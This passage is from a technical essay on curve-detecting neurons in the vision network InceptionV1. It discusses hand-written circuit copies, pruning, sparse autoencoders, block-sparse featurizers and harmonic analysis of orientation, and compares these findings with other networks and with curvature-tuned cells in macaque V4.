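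The reply succeeds against designs with a different structure, but the two kinds of agreement are not independent evidence. Olah gave the copy the same main connections as the trained circuit, so the two were bound to agree in structure. The evidence that InceptionV1 contains those connections comes from looking at its weights, and would be just as good without the copy. The copy shows that those connections are enough to detect arcs. Someone could have read the large weights correctly and still missed something the circuit needs to detect arcs at all, and a working copy makes that much less likely.

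The hand-written circuit does not show that the large weights alone produce the curve detectors' behavior in the trained network. They might be sufficient in a clean copy while smaller weights change the result in InceptionV1. *Pruning* a network tests this more directly, because the weights that remain are the network's own. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes such an experiment on a neuron in AlexNet that appears to detect concentric circles. The researchers removed the weights least needed to preserve the neuron's responses, then compared its responses to circles before and after pruning. A pruned circuit shows which of the network's own connections are enough, but unlike a hand-written circuit, it doesn't come with an explanation that a person can state.

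Combining the two methods would give stronger evidence. Researchers could prune the inputs of the ten curve neurons down to the lines and early curves that the tangent rule uses, then compare the pruned neurons with both the intact neurons and the copy. If all three responded alike to drawn arcs, that would strongly support the claim that InceptionV1 detects arcs in the way the group described.

Pruning can also test purity, which the copy can't. For a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* looked for one set of weights that preserves the response to terriers and another that preserves the response to cylinders. As a control, the researchers split the same images at random into two halves and found that the weights for each half largely overlapped. The same procedure could compare the photographs of curves that excite 3b:379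 with the photographs that Cammarata did not label as curves. A large overlap would suggest that one mechanism produces both responses.

Another test of the reply is to compare the intermediate layers, since the copy makes predictions about them and a model without such layers does not. For example, if the echo is about the same size in the hand-written 3a neurons as in the trained ones, and the hand-written 3b neurons lose it, the two networks match in a step of the computation as well as in its result. This test could not show that ten separate rotated detectors are the right description of the trained layer, because the program assumes that description. *Structuring Sparsity* later disputed it.

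### Putting the copy inside InceptionV1

Nanda points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the curve circuit is not "end-to-end", because it explains the output of some neurons in the middle of the network and not the network's final output. The handwritten copy is limited in the same way, since it shows how a neuron can respond to curves but not whether the response is good enough for the layers that use it.

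Replacing the trained neurons with the hand-written ones would test this. For each photograph, a program would overwrite the outputs of the ten neurons at all 28 × 28 positions with the copy's outputs, then run the rest of InceptionV1 as usual. The copy's outputs would first need rescaling to the originals' range, since 4a learned its weights from the originals. The test would measure the effect on classification accuracy. Neither Olah's talk nor the description of the copy in *Zoom In* gives an accuracy figure for such a replacement.

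The figure would mean little without a baseline. The ten neurons are only a small part of a layer of 480, and InceptionV1 might classify most photographs correctly without them. A copy that did nothing useful could then appear to be an excellent substitute. The fair measure is how much of the lost accuracy the copy restores:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{a_{\text{copy}} - a_{\text{removed}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{removed}}}.$$

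Here $a_{\text{removed}}$ is the accuracy when the ten outputs are fixed at their average values, so they carry no information about the photograph. Suppose, for example, that accuracy is 69% with the trained neurons, 67% without them and 68.2% with the copy. The copy then restores 60% of the accuracy that the neurons contribute, even though total accuracy is only 0.8 points below the original.

Such a test would also measure how much the copy's shortfall reduces accuracy, since ImageNet photographs are full of colour and texture. Researchers could compute the share of accuracy the copy restores separately for colour photographs and for the same photographs in grey. If the copy restored much more in grey, a large part of what the trained neurons contribute would depend on handling colour, which the group's rules for shape leave out.

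## Later analyses of the same layer: is the neuron the right unit?

Olah gave the hand-written copy one neuron for each curve orientation, but the trained network may be more complicated. Its ten curve neurons make up about 2% of layer 3b, and the layer could also carry information about curves in combinations of neurons, which studying one neuron at a time would miss. Since 2024, researchers have searched 3b for such combinations using methods that had become popular in language model research.

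### Features from a sparse autoencoder

At one position in the image, the outputs of a layer's neurons form a list of numbers $x$, the activation vector. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, and each $d_i$ is a learned direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. It is never negative, because the autoencoder computes it with a set of weights followed by a ReLU. Training minimises

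$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this sparsity penalty. The autoencoder has more features than the layer has neurons, but the penalty keeps most features at zero on any one input.

A direction may point along a single neuron's axis, so the autoencoder could return the ten curve neurons if they were the best units for describing curves.

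Gorton trained an autoencoder on the 5×5 branch of 3b, which contains the curve neurons. The autoencoder had 768 features, eight for each of the branch's 96 neurons, and she trained it on 5 billion activation vectors. She took ten positions from each photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small ones. She then recorded how the features responded to drawn arcs.

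Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations between those the neurons prefer, filling several of the gaps on a radial tuning curve.

The layer can therefore still have information about orientations that fall in a gap in the neurons' coverage. In the earlier invented example, an arc halfway across an 80-degree gap drives each neighbouring neuron to 14% of its peak. A very faint arc at one neighbour's preferred orientation could drive that neighbour to the same 14%, so its activation alone could not distinguish the two arcs. The other neighbour's activation could, and so could that of any double curve neuron that happens to respond to only one of them. A feature in the gap is a direction that combines these neurons' responses.

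Gorton presented this work at a workshop at the 2024 ICML machine learning conference and described it as a very early report. She gave examples she believed were representative and did not try to establish the trend systematically. This matters little for the curve gaps, because a few clear features at the missing orientations are enough to show that the layer distinguishes them.

### Splitting the double curve neuron

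The autoencoder also split the double curve neuron 3b:359. The three features with the largest weights on this neuron were a left curve, a right curve and a double curve. The first two would be expected if two separate curve features share the neuron through superposition. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. At higher penalties, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, and those of the left and right features rose.

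This could happen because of the penalty on total activation. As an invented example, suppose that a left curve adds 3 to the output of 3b:359 and 4 to the output of another neuron. A single left-curve direction can represent this with a total activation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, while separate features for the two neurons need 3 + 4 = 7. However, a feature for 3b:359 alone is useful for both left and right curves, so training may settle on it when the penalty is weak. A stronger penalty favors separate left and right directions.

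The result supports the view that 3b:359 is a shared neuron and that its two curves are the real features, but it is not conclusive, because a higher penalty can also suppress a real feature that occurs rarely or adds little to the reconstruction. If the double feature turned out to respond to photographs that contain both curves at once, perhaps in an S-shape or a narrow object, there would be some reason to keep it as a feature.

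The autoencoder can also split neurons that seem closer to detecting a single feature. It split 3b:376, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

### Features that spread across branches

Gorton trained autoencoders on one branch to save computation. She expected the network to place each feature in the branch with the most suitable filter size, as *Branch Specialization* had suggested for curves. She later trained autoencoders on all of 3b and found this was largely wrong. The features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of their positive weight there, others had almost none there, and many were spread across several branches. She therefore cautioned that an autoencoder trained on one branch misses some features, though she did not think this invalidated the features she had already found.

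The 5×5 branch has a fifth of the layer's neurons, so 80% is four times what an even spread would give. The most concentrated features were disproportionately curve detectors, which agrees with the earlier finding about neurons. But even these features had about a fifth of their positive weight on neurons outside the branch, where the OpenAI group had found no curve-related neurons.

That remaining fifth has two possible explanations. Neurons in the other branches might help represent curves, in which case a study of ten neurons leaves out part of the representation. Or a boundary or texture neuron might often fire alongside a curve, and the autoencoder might include it in the curve's direction for that reason. Testing with drawn arcs that have no texture would help separate these cases, because a neuron that only accompanies curves in photographs should not respond to the arcs.

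### Why an autoencoder fills gaps

Later research makes it doubtful that the network has a definite number of curve detectors, though the phrase "missing curve detectors" in Gorton's title suggests that it does and that some had been overlooked. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained autoencoders on points from a circle in a plane. The data had only two dimensions and no preferred positions, yet the autoencoders could slightly reduce their loss by using more features, each covering a shorter arc of the circle.

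The arithmetic of the 3b:359 example applies here too. Put $n$ features of length 1 evenly around a circle of radius 1. A point that lies exactly on a feature costs a total activation of 1. A point halfway between two features needs both of them, at a total cost of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(180°/n)}.$$

This is 1.41 with four features, 1.08 with eight, 1.02 with sixteen and 1.005 with 32. Adding features always helps, but by less and less. The number of features an autoencoder places on the circle therefore depends on its size, the sparsity penalty and what else it has to represent, so we can learn little about the data from that number.

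Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave a more general account of how autoencoders represent curved structures. They define a manifold loosely as a curved, low-dimensional structure on which a network's activations appear to lie, and admit in a footnote that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". An autoencoder can capture a manifold with a small fixed group of features that are all active at every point, with activations that vary from point to point. It can also tile the manifold, so that each feature responds only within one region, much like neurons with overlapping receptive fields. They found mostly a mixture of the two with many redundant features, which they call dilution.

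They tested this on artificial data made from known manifolds, with four present in each sample. The autoencoder captured the manifolds best when it could use about four features at a time, and did worse when it could use fewer or many more. They also pointed out that one manifold has many equally good tilings, so two training runs can give different features without either being wrong.

On this account, the features in the orientation gaps are good evidence that 3b's activity varies with orientation there. Another training run might have put them at different angles, so they are poor evidence that the layer has additional detectors at those particular angles. This doubt does not apply to the ten neurons, whose orientations are fixed in InceptionV1's own weights.

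### Rotated copies as one feature

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, studied the family of curve detectors with a different method that builds in rotation. She rotated each photograph to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and mirrored each rotated copy, making 32 versions. For a chosen point in the photograph, she recorded 3b's activation vector at the corresponding point in every version.

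Her group crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it receives only the activation vector from the unaltered photograph and has to predict the vectors for all 32 versions. Each feature's direction therefore has 32 blocks, one per version. The block for a 90-degree turn contains the pattern of neurons that should fire after the photograph is turned by 90 degrees. For example, a feature for an arch should contain the arch neurons in its first block and the neurons for curves opening sideways in its 90-degree block.

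Comparing a feature's blocks reveals its symmetry. If the blocks for 0 and 180 degrees are alike, the layer responds to the feature in the same way after half a turn. A line feature matched itself after 180 degrees, but the curve features did so only after a full turn. Drawn arcs had already shown that the ten neurons in 3b have no second response at 180 degrees, and this result confirms the same for curve features that combine many neurons.

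Two features belong to the same family if shifting the blocks of one makes it similar to the other. Sorting the features this way produced clusters that largely matched the families people had identified by hand in 3b, and the clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary autoencoder. The match is useful because the earlier sorting depended on human judgment. It does not settle whether curve orientation is continuous or discrete, because the method samples orientation at 16 angles. Gorton mentions an earlier observation of hers as evidence that the curve features form a manifold.

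### Blocks of directions

Thomas Fel and a group that included Cammarata pursued this idea in June 2026, in *Structuring Sparsity*. They replaced the single direction with a block, a group of directions that the method switches on or off together. A block-sparse featurizer divides its directions into blocks of $b$ directions each. In the version they used on the curve neurons, the directions within block $g$ are perpendicular to one another and form the rows of a matrix $D_g$. The method computes

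$$z_g = \gamma\, x D_g^{\top},$$

which is a list of $b$ coordinates, with $\gamma$ a single learned scale for all blocks. It keeps the $k$ blocks for which the length $\lVert z_g \rVert$ is greatest, sets the others to zero, and approximates $x$ by the sum of the terms $z_g D_g$ that remain. A sparse autoencoder is roughly the case $b = 1$.

Suppose a block has two directions, and a curve of orientation $\theta$ and strength $r$ has coordinates $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$ in it. The length of this vector is $r$, the curve's strength, and its angle gives the orientation. The method penalizes one active block whatever the angle, so the penalty does not favor dividing the circle into slices.

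The coordinates can be negative, unlike the activations of sparse autoencoder features. With only nonnegative coordinates, two perpendicular directions would cover just a quarter of the circle, and a method would need more directions to cover the rest.

Fel's group first tested the method on artificial data built from 128 known factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half the factors were single directions, and half were shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was the sum of four randomly chosen factors. The group then matched each factor to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, and measured the share of the factor's variance that this block reproduced. The three versions of the block method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, while a method given the true factors would score about 0.99. A sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though it could combine as many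 features for each factor as the factor had dimensions.

Two other recent methods for finding multi-dimensional features at first scored 0.71 and 0.38, below the blocks. Their scores rose to 0.85 and 0.88 when the researchers changed them to use the same principle, adding up a few active groups. The principle therefore seems to matter more than the details of any one version, at least for data of this kind.

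### One block for every orientation

In InceptionV1, Fel's group gave each block 16 directions, far more than are needed to represent a circle. One block was active for drawn curves at every orientation. On a radial plot, the ten neurons and the autoencoder features appear as separate petals, while the block appears as one connected region around the circle. The group concluded that the neurons and autoencoder features are partial views of a single continuous representation of curve orientation.

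They next asked how the block represents the angle. Let $m(\theta)$ be the block's contribution to the activation vector when the drawn curve has orientation $\theta$. After a full turn the drawing is the same again, so $m(\theta)$ traces a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of harmonics,

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(p_\omega \cos \omega\theta + q_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right),$$

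where $m_0$, $p_\omega$ and $q_\omega$ are fixed vectors. The part with $\omega = 1$ goes round once while the curve turns through 360 degrees, and the part with $\omega = 2$ goes round twice. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

The output of one neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, so the harmonics determine how it responds as a curve's orientation $\theta$ changes. If the neuron's preferred orientation is $a$, an output that followed $\cos(\theta - a)$ would peak once around the circle, while one that followed $\cos 2(\theta - a)$ would peak twice, at $a$ and $a + 180°$. The table gives the values for some angles and the sum of the first three harmonics.

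| Angle from the preferred orientation | $\cos(\theta-a)$ | $\cos 2(\theta-a)$ | $\cos 3(\theta-a)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

A neuron that followed only the first harmonic would respond over half the circle. One that combined all three harmonics equally would respond mainly within 45 degrees of its preferred orientation. It would also respond weakly, at less than 0.06, about 128 degrees away, but a small negative bias would remove that response. The result would be a narrow petal like those of the neurons in 3b.

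Other mixtures of harmonics give an echo, a smaller second peak opposite the preferred orientation. If a neuron's output followed $0.5\cos(\theta-a) + \cos 2(\theta-a)$, it would be 1.5 at the preferred orientation, −1 at right angles to it, and 0.5 at 180 degrees from it. The early curve neurons in 3a have this kind of echo. The network removes it in 3b by strengthening the odd harmonics, which are negative at 180 degrees, relative to the second.

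### Neurons that repeat after half a turn

Researchers had already observed that some families of neurons repeat after a 180-degree rotation. Fel's group proposed that this happens because these neurons respond to the second harmonic of the curve manifold.

The explanation is mathematically correct, since any response that repeats after half a turn contains only even harmonics, but the observation it explains may not be about curve neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* attributes the observation to the article on equivariance, in which Olah and colleagues wrote that some features "wrap around at 180 degrees due to symmetry". Their examples appear to be edge and line detectors. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so a line detector's response must repeat there whether or not the layer has a curve manifold. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse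 Featurizers*, a blog post about the same research, credit the observation to a different article, the overview of the network's early layers.

Gorton's line feature, which matched itself after a 180-degree rotation, also fits the simpler explanation. Lines and curves may still share a block, because the second harmonic encodes the orientation of the tangent but not which way the curve bends, and a line detector would respond to that part of the signal. Showing that lines and curves share one representation would require drawing straight lines and checking that they activate the second harmonic of the same block.

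### How much of the result comes from the method?

A Fourier decomposition can describe any closed loop, so finding higher harmonics does not show that they mean anything. Fel's group tested whether the method had created them by keeping the first harmonic of the layer's real response, replacing everything else with random noise of the same total size, and passing the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for the real response. The harmonics therefore came from InceptionV1, and their shares were even larger in its unprocessed response.

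This comparison rules out noise, but it leaves out the most natural alternative, which is a set of separate curve detectors. Suppose all the neurons have the bell-shaped response from the earlier example about gaps, with the same width $s$. Moving a bell-shaped curve around the circle changes the position of its harmonics but not their size. The share of variance in harmonic $\omega$ is therefore proportional to

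$$e^{-s^2\omega^2},$$

with $s$ in radians, however the neurons are spaced. The last column of the table applies this to that example's width of 20 degrees.

| Harmonic | Response of the layer | Contribution of the block | Separate bell-shaped detectors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |

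The close match to the layer's response is partly luck, since 20 degrees was only a rough fit to 3b:379 and the layer contains many other neurons. But the calculation shows that ordinary detectors with narrow petals produce harmonics of about this size. The harmonics are real, but the ten neurons described in 2020 already imply them, so they can't be used as evidence that the layer has a continuous code instead of separate detectors.

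The fourth harmonic also deserves more attention than Fel's group gave it. Its share is 7.2% by their own figures, more than half that of the third, although they wrote that nothing beyond the third comes near the first three. Bell-shaped petals would produce a gradual decline like this, which gives no special status to the first three harmonics.

Block size matters too. Each harmonic of a loop like this needs its own plane (two directions), so the first three harmonics need six directions. A two-direction block could hold only the first harmonic, which has less than half of the layer's variance, and the method would have to use more blocks for the rest. When the same researchers studied the vision model DINOv3, they found that blocks of two to four directions gave the most compact description. If they had used blocks of that size on InceptionV1, they would probably have found several curve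 blocks, and it would have been harder to conclude that a single block holds the manifold.

With 16 directions, a block can also contain the axes of all ten curve neurons, and it would then be active whenever any of them fired, which is at most orientations. The grouping of the curve directions is still informative, because training used no information about which directions belonged together and could have mixed some of them with fur or colour. Neighbouring curve neurons fire on the same arcs, so one shared block gives a lower training loss than two. This overlap links each neuron to the next around the full circle of orientations.

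The artificial test can't settle the question because its data fit the method's assumption exactly. Each point was a sum of a few low-dimensional shapes, without noise. The researchers hypothesize that real networks have this kind of structure. A useful control would be a second artificial layer containing only ten independent, bell-shaped detectors. If the block method joined them into one region with several harmonics, as the calculation suggests it would, the same result in InceptionV1 could not distinguish the two cases.

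### Detectors, samples of a population, or both

The 2026 result and the 2020 study are consistent on most of the facts but differ on what researchers should treat as the unit of analysis.

The first argument for treating the population as the unit is that it can encode orientation more precisely than one neuron. Take two neurons that prefer orientations 36 degrees apart, with the same bell-shaped responses as before. If an arc is rotated $d$ degrees from the first neuron's preferred orientation towards the second's, the first response divided by the second is $e^{(1296-72d)/800}$. This ratio is about 5 when the arc matches the first neuron, 2.2 when it is a quarter of the way to the second, and 1 at the midpoint. A later neuron that compared the two neurons could estimate the arc's orientation much more finely than the 36 degrees between them. If the image became fainter and both responses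 halved, the ratio would stay the same. With only one neuron, a weak response may mean either a faint arc or a misaligned one.

Fel's group noted that human vision achieves this kind of precision, finer than the spacing of the detectors, by using the graded activity of many cells. The irregular spacing of the ten neurons also fits the population view. There is no visual reason for the network to leave large gaps at some curve orientations, so the uneven spacing makes more sense if the ten angles are arbitrary samples of a continuous quantity that other neurons help to cover.

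In InceptionV1, however, neurons differ from other directions because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If someone rotated the axes of the layer, the ReLU would cut off different values and the network would compute something else. A block has no preferred axes, since the method works equally well after any rotation of the directions inside it. That is convenient for describing a smooth manifold, but it leaves out that the layer outputs a separate, non-negative value for each neuron. The weights are also evidence for treating the neuron as the unit, because researchers could explain the connections from individual early curve detectors to individual 3b curve detectors with one simple rule.

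*Structuring Sparsity* argues that a method that assumes isolated directions should be expected to divide a curve manifold into many pieces. This explains the autoencoder features well, but not the neurons, which also divide the circle into pieces even though InceptionV1 learned them by classifying photographs, without a featurizer. The paper cites a 2018 theoretical result that may be more relevant: networks whose outputs preserve the similarities between their inputs develop neurons that each respond to one region of a manifold. If something similar applies to InceptionV1, the separate detectors are how a layer of ReLU neurons represents a continuous quantity, and "separate detectors" and "a curve manifold" describe the same thing.

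It seems best, then, to treat the neuron as the unit when asking what makes 3b:379 fire or which weights produce its response, and the population as the unit when asking what 3b represents about a curve's orientation. Calling 3b:379 a curve detector is accurate, but a list of ten detectors is an incomplete account of what the layer represents about orientation. At the population level, the number ten and the particular angles don't matter in themselves.

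An experiment could show which unit matters more to the rest of the network. The analysis of the curve block was statistical, and Fel's group changed activations only in the image generator SDXL, where moving within a block changed the generated picture smoothly. In InceptionV1, a researcher could show the network an arc, replace the block's contribution with the one for an arc turned by 20 degrees, and check whether the circle and spiral neurons in 4a respond as if the arc had turned. They could then make the same change to only the ten neurons. If both changes had the same effect, the ten neurons would carry nearly all the orientation information that 4a uses. If changing the block had a much larger effect, neurons outside the family would carry some of that information.

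The choice of unit also affects how to interpret the earlier experiment with photographs. The OpenAI group's measure gave the strong activations of 3b:379 the most weight. In a population code, weak activations matter too, because comparing a strong neuron with a weak neighbour locates the curve. Later layers may depend on some of the weak responses that Cammarata labelled as imperfect curves because the curves were slightly off the preferred orientation.

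## Curve detectors in other networks and in monkey cortex

The evidence so far comes from one network with one set of trained weights. If the curve neurons were an accident of InceptionV1's design or training, understanding them would reveal little about other vision systems. Olah and colleagues proposed instead that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form across models and tasks, an idea they called universality.

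"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compares universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits, to the similarity of cells across species, without which it would not make sense to study cells in general. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue visual features in a kind of periodic table and use it for each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

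### Curve neurons in other convolutional networks

Olah and colleagues reported curve neurons in every vision model they had explored in detail, and found hints of them in earlier research going back to 2013. They showed examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 next to those from InceptionV1. They also observed that a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch, and in models trained on Places365. Places365 labels name scenes, so networks do not seem to need object labels to develop such features. But ImageNet and Places365 both consist of photographs, and the same kinds of curved objects appear in both.

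This evidence comes from looking at neurons, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They did not say how many models they had examined, how many curve neurons each had, or how those neurons responded to drawn arcs. Someone who scans several hundred neurons will probably find a few that look like curve detectors. It would be harder to find by chance a whole family of neurons that covers many orientations and has the same pattern of weights leading into each member.

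"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes what it would take to show that the same features and circuits form across models. Researchers would first characterise several features closely and show that those features form in many models. Correlated activity would not be enough, because different features can fire on many of the same photographs. They would then trace the features through several layers of each model and check that the weights between them have the same structure.

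The group came closer to this standard with high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports such neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and each network's family covers the full circle of orientations. The researchers also split the weights leading into these neurons into two main patterns. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, as in InceptionV1, one pattern came from detectors of fine texture and the other from detectors of coarse texture, with opposite effects on the two sides. The equivalent result for curves would be that lines and early curves excite a curve neuron in VGG19 along the tangent and opposed curves inhibit it.

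The group's planned third article on curve neurons, which was to compare models, seems never to have appeared. The articles after *Curve Circuits* in the thread cover visualising weights, branch specialisation, and banded weights in the final layers of vision models. When Gorton cited the detailed studies of curve detectors in 2024, she listed only the first two articles.

Other researchers have since measured universality on a much larger scale, though not for curves. Mahner (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the pattern of similarities between objects in each of 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions. He then estimated how often each dimension reappeared in other models. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret than those specific to one model, and they depended more on what an image showed. This supports the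 general idea of universality, but a dimension of similarity between objects is very different from a neuron that detects an arc. An analogous study of curves would count how many of the 162 models contain a family of curve detectors and report which ones don't.

### Curve features in a vision transformer

The networks with curve neurons discussed so far in this section are all convolutional, so their shared design might explain why they all have them. Vision transformers work differently. The one studied most closely in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (September 2025) cuts a photograph into patches 16 pixels square and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the lists, partly by passing information between patches.

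The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such transformers. One was trained on labelled photographs, CLIP on images paired with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone. The researchers then annotated 200 features in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 non-specialists rated the learned features as easier to interpret than the transformers' own neurons.

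Some features in the second layer of the label-trained transformer looked like curve detectors. To test them, the researchers drew images with a curve in every patch and varied the curves' angle and curvature. Each feature responded around a particular angle, and together the features covered all 360 degrees. Their radial tuning curves look much like those of the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's layer 3b.

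The plot can make the features look cleaner than they are, however. For each angle, the researchers took the highest activation over all patches and all images with that angle, whatever the curvature, so a feature that responded to only one curvature would still produce a full petal. Position may matter too. The researchers describe a feature in an earlier layer that detects L-shaped corners only when the corner lies within a single patch, not when it is split between patches. Curves drawn inside patches would not reveal whether the curve features have the same weakness.

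The curves were also probably much smaller than those that excite the curve detectors in 3b. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through only about 15 degrees as it crosses a 16-pixel patch, so it looks nearly straight. It would need a radius of 16 pixels to turn through 60 degrees in the same patch. The drawn curves are closer in size to the tiny curves of conv2d2, where neurons have receptive fields 19 pixels wide, than to those of 3b.

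The biggest difference from InceptionV1 is that the transformer's detectors are learned features, not neurons. Autoencoders split up continuous quantities, so we would expect a ring of curve features from any layer that represents curve orientation. The result is good evidence that the transformer represents curve orientation, but it doesn't show that the transformer has separate units for different orientations. It still counts in favour of universality as Olah and colleagues stated it, since their features need not be single neurons.

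The researchers also traced the inputs to one of these features, which is in the next layer and responds to the upper halves of curves. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and line and curve detectors together feed the larger curve detector. They found similar circuits in CLIP and DINOv2, and considered the resemblance to InceptionV1 remarkable because the architectures are so different.

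To find these connections, the researchers estimated how much a later feature would change if an earlier one returned to its median activation. They averaged each feature over all patches, which kept the calculation manageable but discarded where in the image the feature was active. The circuit therefore shows that lines contribute to curves, but not that the lines have to lie along the curve. In InceptionV1, that arrangement was the main discovery, because the same lines in a jumble would not form an arc. The researchers concluded only that the two kinds of network "may share similar mechanisms", and noted that the early layers of transformers work more patch by patch.

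### Cells that prefer curves in monkeys

The drawn arcs followed the example of experiments on area V4 in macaque monkeys. V4 lies between V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Cells in V1 respond to edges and lines at particular orientations, while cells in IT respond to whole objects and faces.

*Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex* reports an early experiment that compared the responses of 118 V4 cells to straight, concentric, radial and hyperbolic stripes. About 16% of the cells responded significantly more to the concentric, radial and hyperbolic stripes, 8% responded significantly more to the straight ones, and the other 76% had no significant preference.

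The closest counterpart to the drawn arcs is an experiment that Pasupathy (2006) summarises, in which she and a colleague tested V4 cells with single angles and curves. The cells had strong, systematic preferences for both the orientation and the sharpness of these shapes. That finding partly motivated the design of Pasupathy and Connor's larger set of closed shapes. They recorded from 109 cells, chosen because preliminary tests had shown that they were sensitive to complex shapes.

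No cell responded to just one overall shape. As *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* describes the recordings, each cell responded to a variety of very different shapes, but for most cells the effective shapes had a similar piece of boundary in the same place. A cell might prefer any shape with a sharp point on its left side, for example. Researchers summarise this preference with a function of two variables:

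$$g(a,c) = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the angle of a point on the boundary as seen from the centre of the shape, and $c$ is the curvature there, which is negative for a dent and reaches 1 for a sharp point. The cell prefers position $\mu_a$ and curvature $\mu_c$, and the two values of $\sigma$ set how selective it is. The model predicts a strong response when a shape's boundary has curvature close to $\mu_c$ near position $\mu_a$.

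Many V4 cells are selective for how sharply a contour bends, whereas a 3b neuron responds to a wide range of radii. V4 researchers also keep track of which side of the contour belongs to the object. For example, the top of a white disc and an arched notch in the underside of a white block, both on black, have the same contour, but it is a bulge in the disc and a dent in the block. The function above gives them opposite signs of $c$ and different positions. The 3b neurons hardly react to changes in brightness or fill, so they would probably respond similarly to both. Showing both pictures to V4 cells and 3b neurons would test whether they detect the same property.

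The V4 cells also represent a shape collectively. In one analysis, researchers represented each of 109 cells as a peak at its preferred position and curvature, weighted each peak by the cell's response to a shape, and added the peaks. The sum had peaks at the shape's main boundary features, and the researchers used these peaks to approximately reconstruct the shape. This resembles the population view of layer 3b.

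More recent research has shown that such cells cluster in the cortex. Tang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, recorded whole patches of V4 optically and individual neurons with a microscope. They found regions less than a millimetre across whose neurons preferred curved contours to straight-sided ones. These regions were mostly separate from those that prefer particular line orientations. Within them, neurons that preferred circles and neurons that preferred curves at particular orientations formed smaller clusters, though neighbouring neurons still differed considerably in their preferred shapes. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* describes another search for such regions, prompted by the well-established orientation maps in V1 and V2, the second visual area.

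*The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns* cites evidence that two regions after V4 in the visual pathway also respond to curvature. The paper cites researchers who call V4 "curvature emergent" because earlier areas do not seem to process curvature, although others have proposed that cells in V1 already do. Most of the recordings used drawn shapes, as expected in a field that needs controlled stimuli. *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* is an exception. It was unclear how V4 encodes contours in natural images, so the study used contours from photographs and measured their curvature, closure, symmetry and orientation.

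### Showing the monkeys' shapes to AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, repeated the V4 experiment on AlexNet, using the closed shapes from the monkey study, 51 designs at up to eight rotations each. They count 362 distinct shapes, while other accounts of the monkey study give 366. They recorded the responses of all 22,096 distinct units and fitted the position-and-curvature function to each unit, except those whose responses were sparser than those found in V4.

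The model fitted many units well. For one unit in AlexNet's second layer, which preferred a sharp point at the upper left, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.78. The best-fitted V4 cell, which preferred a sharp point on the left, had a correlation of 0.76 before any correction for noise. From the second layer on, the median correlation in AlexNet was somewhat higher than in V4. But a biological cell responds differently each time it sees the same shape, which lowers its correlation with any model. After correction for this noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any AlexNet layer. The researchers concluded that AlexNet's units cover most of the range found in V4.

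They then checked whether the function would fit any set of responses. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units had correlations below 0.07. In an untrained network with random weights, about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, but none reached the highest values found in the trained network or in V4. So convolution and simple shapes can produce moderate curvature tuning without training, but the strongest tuning depends on training, even though AlexNet's training included no information about boundaries.

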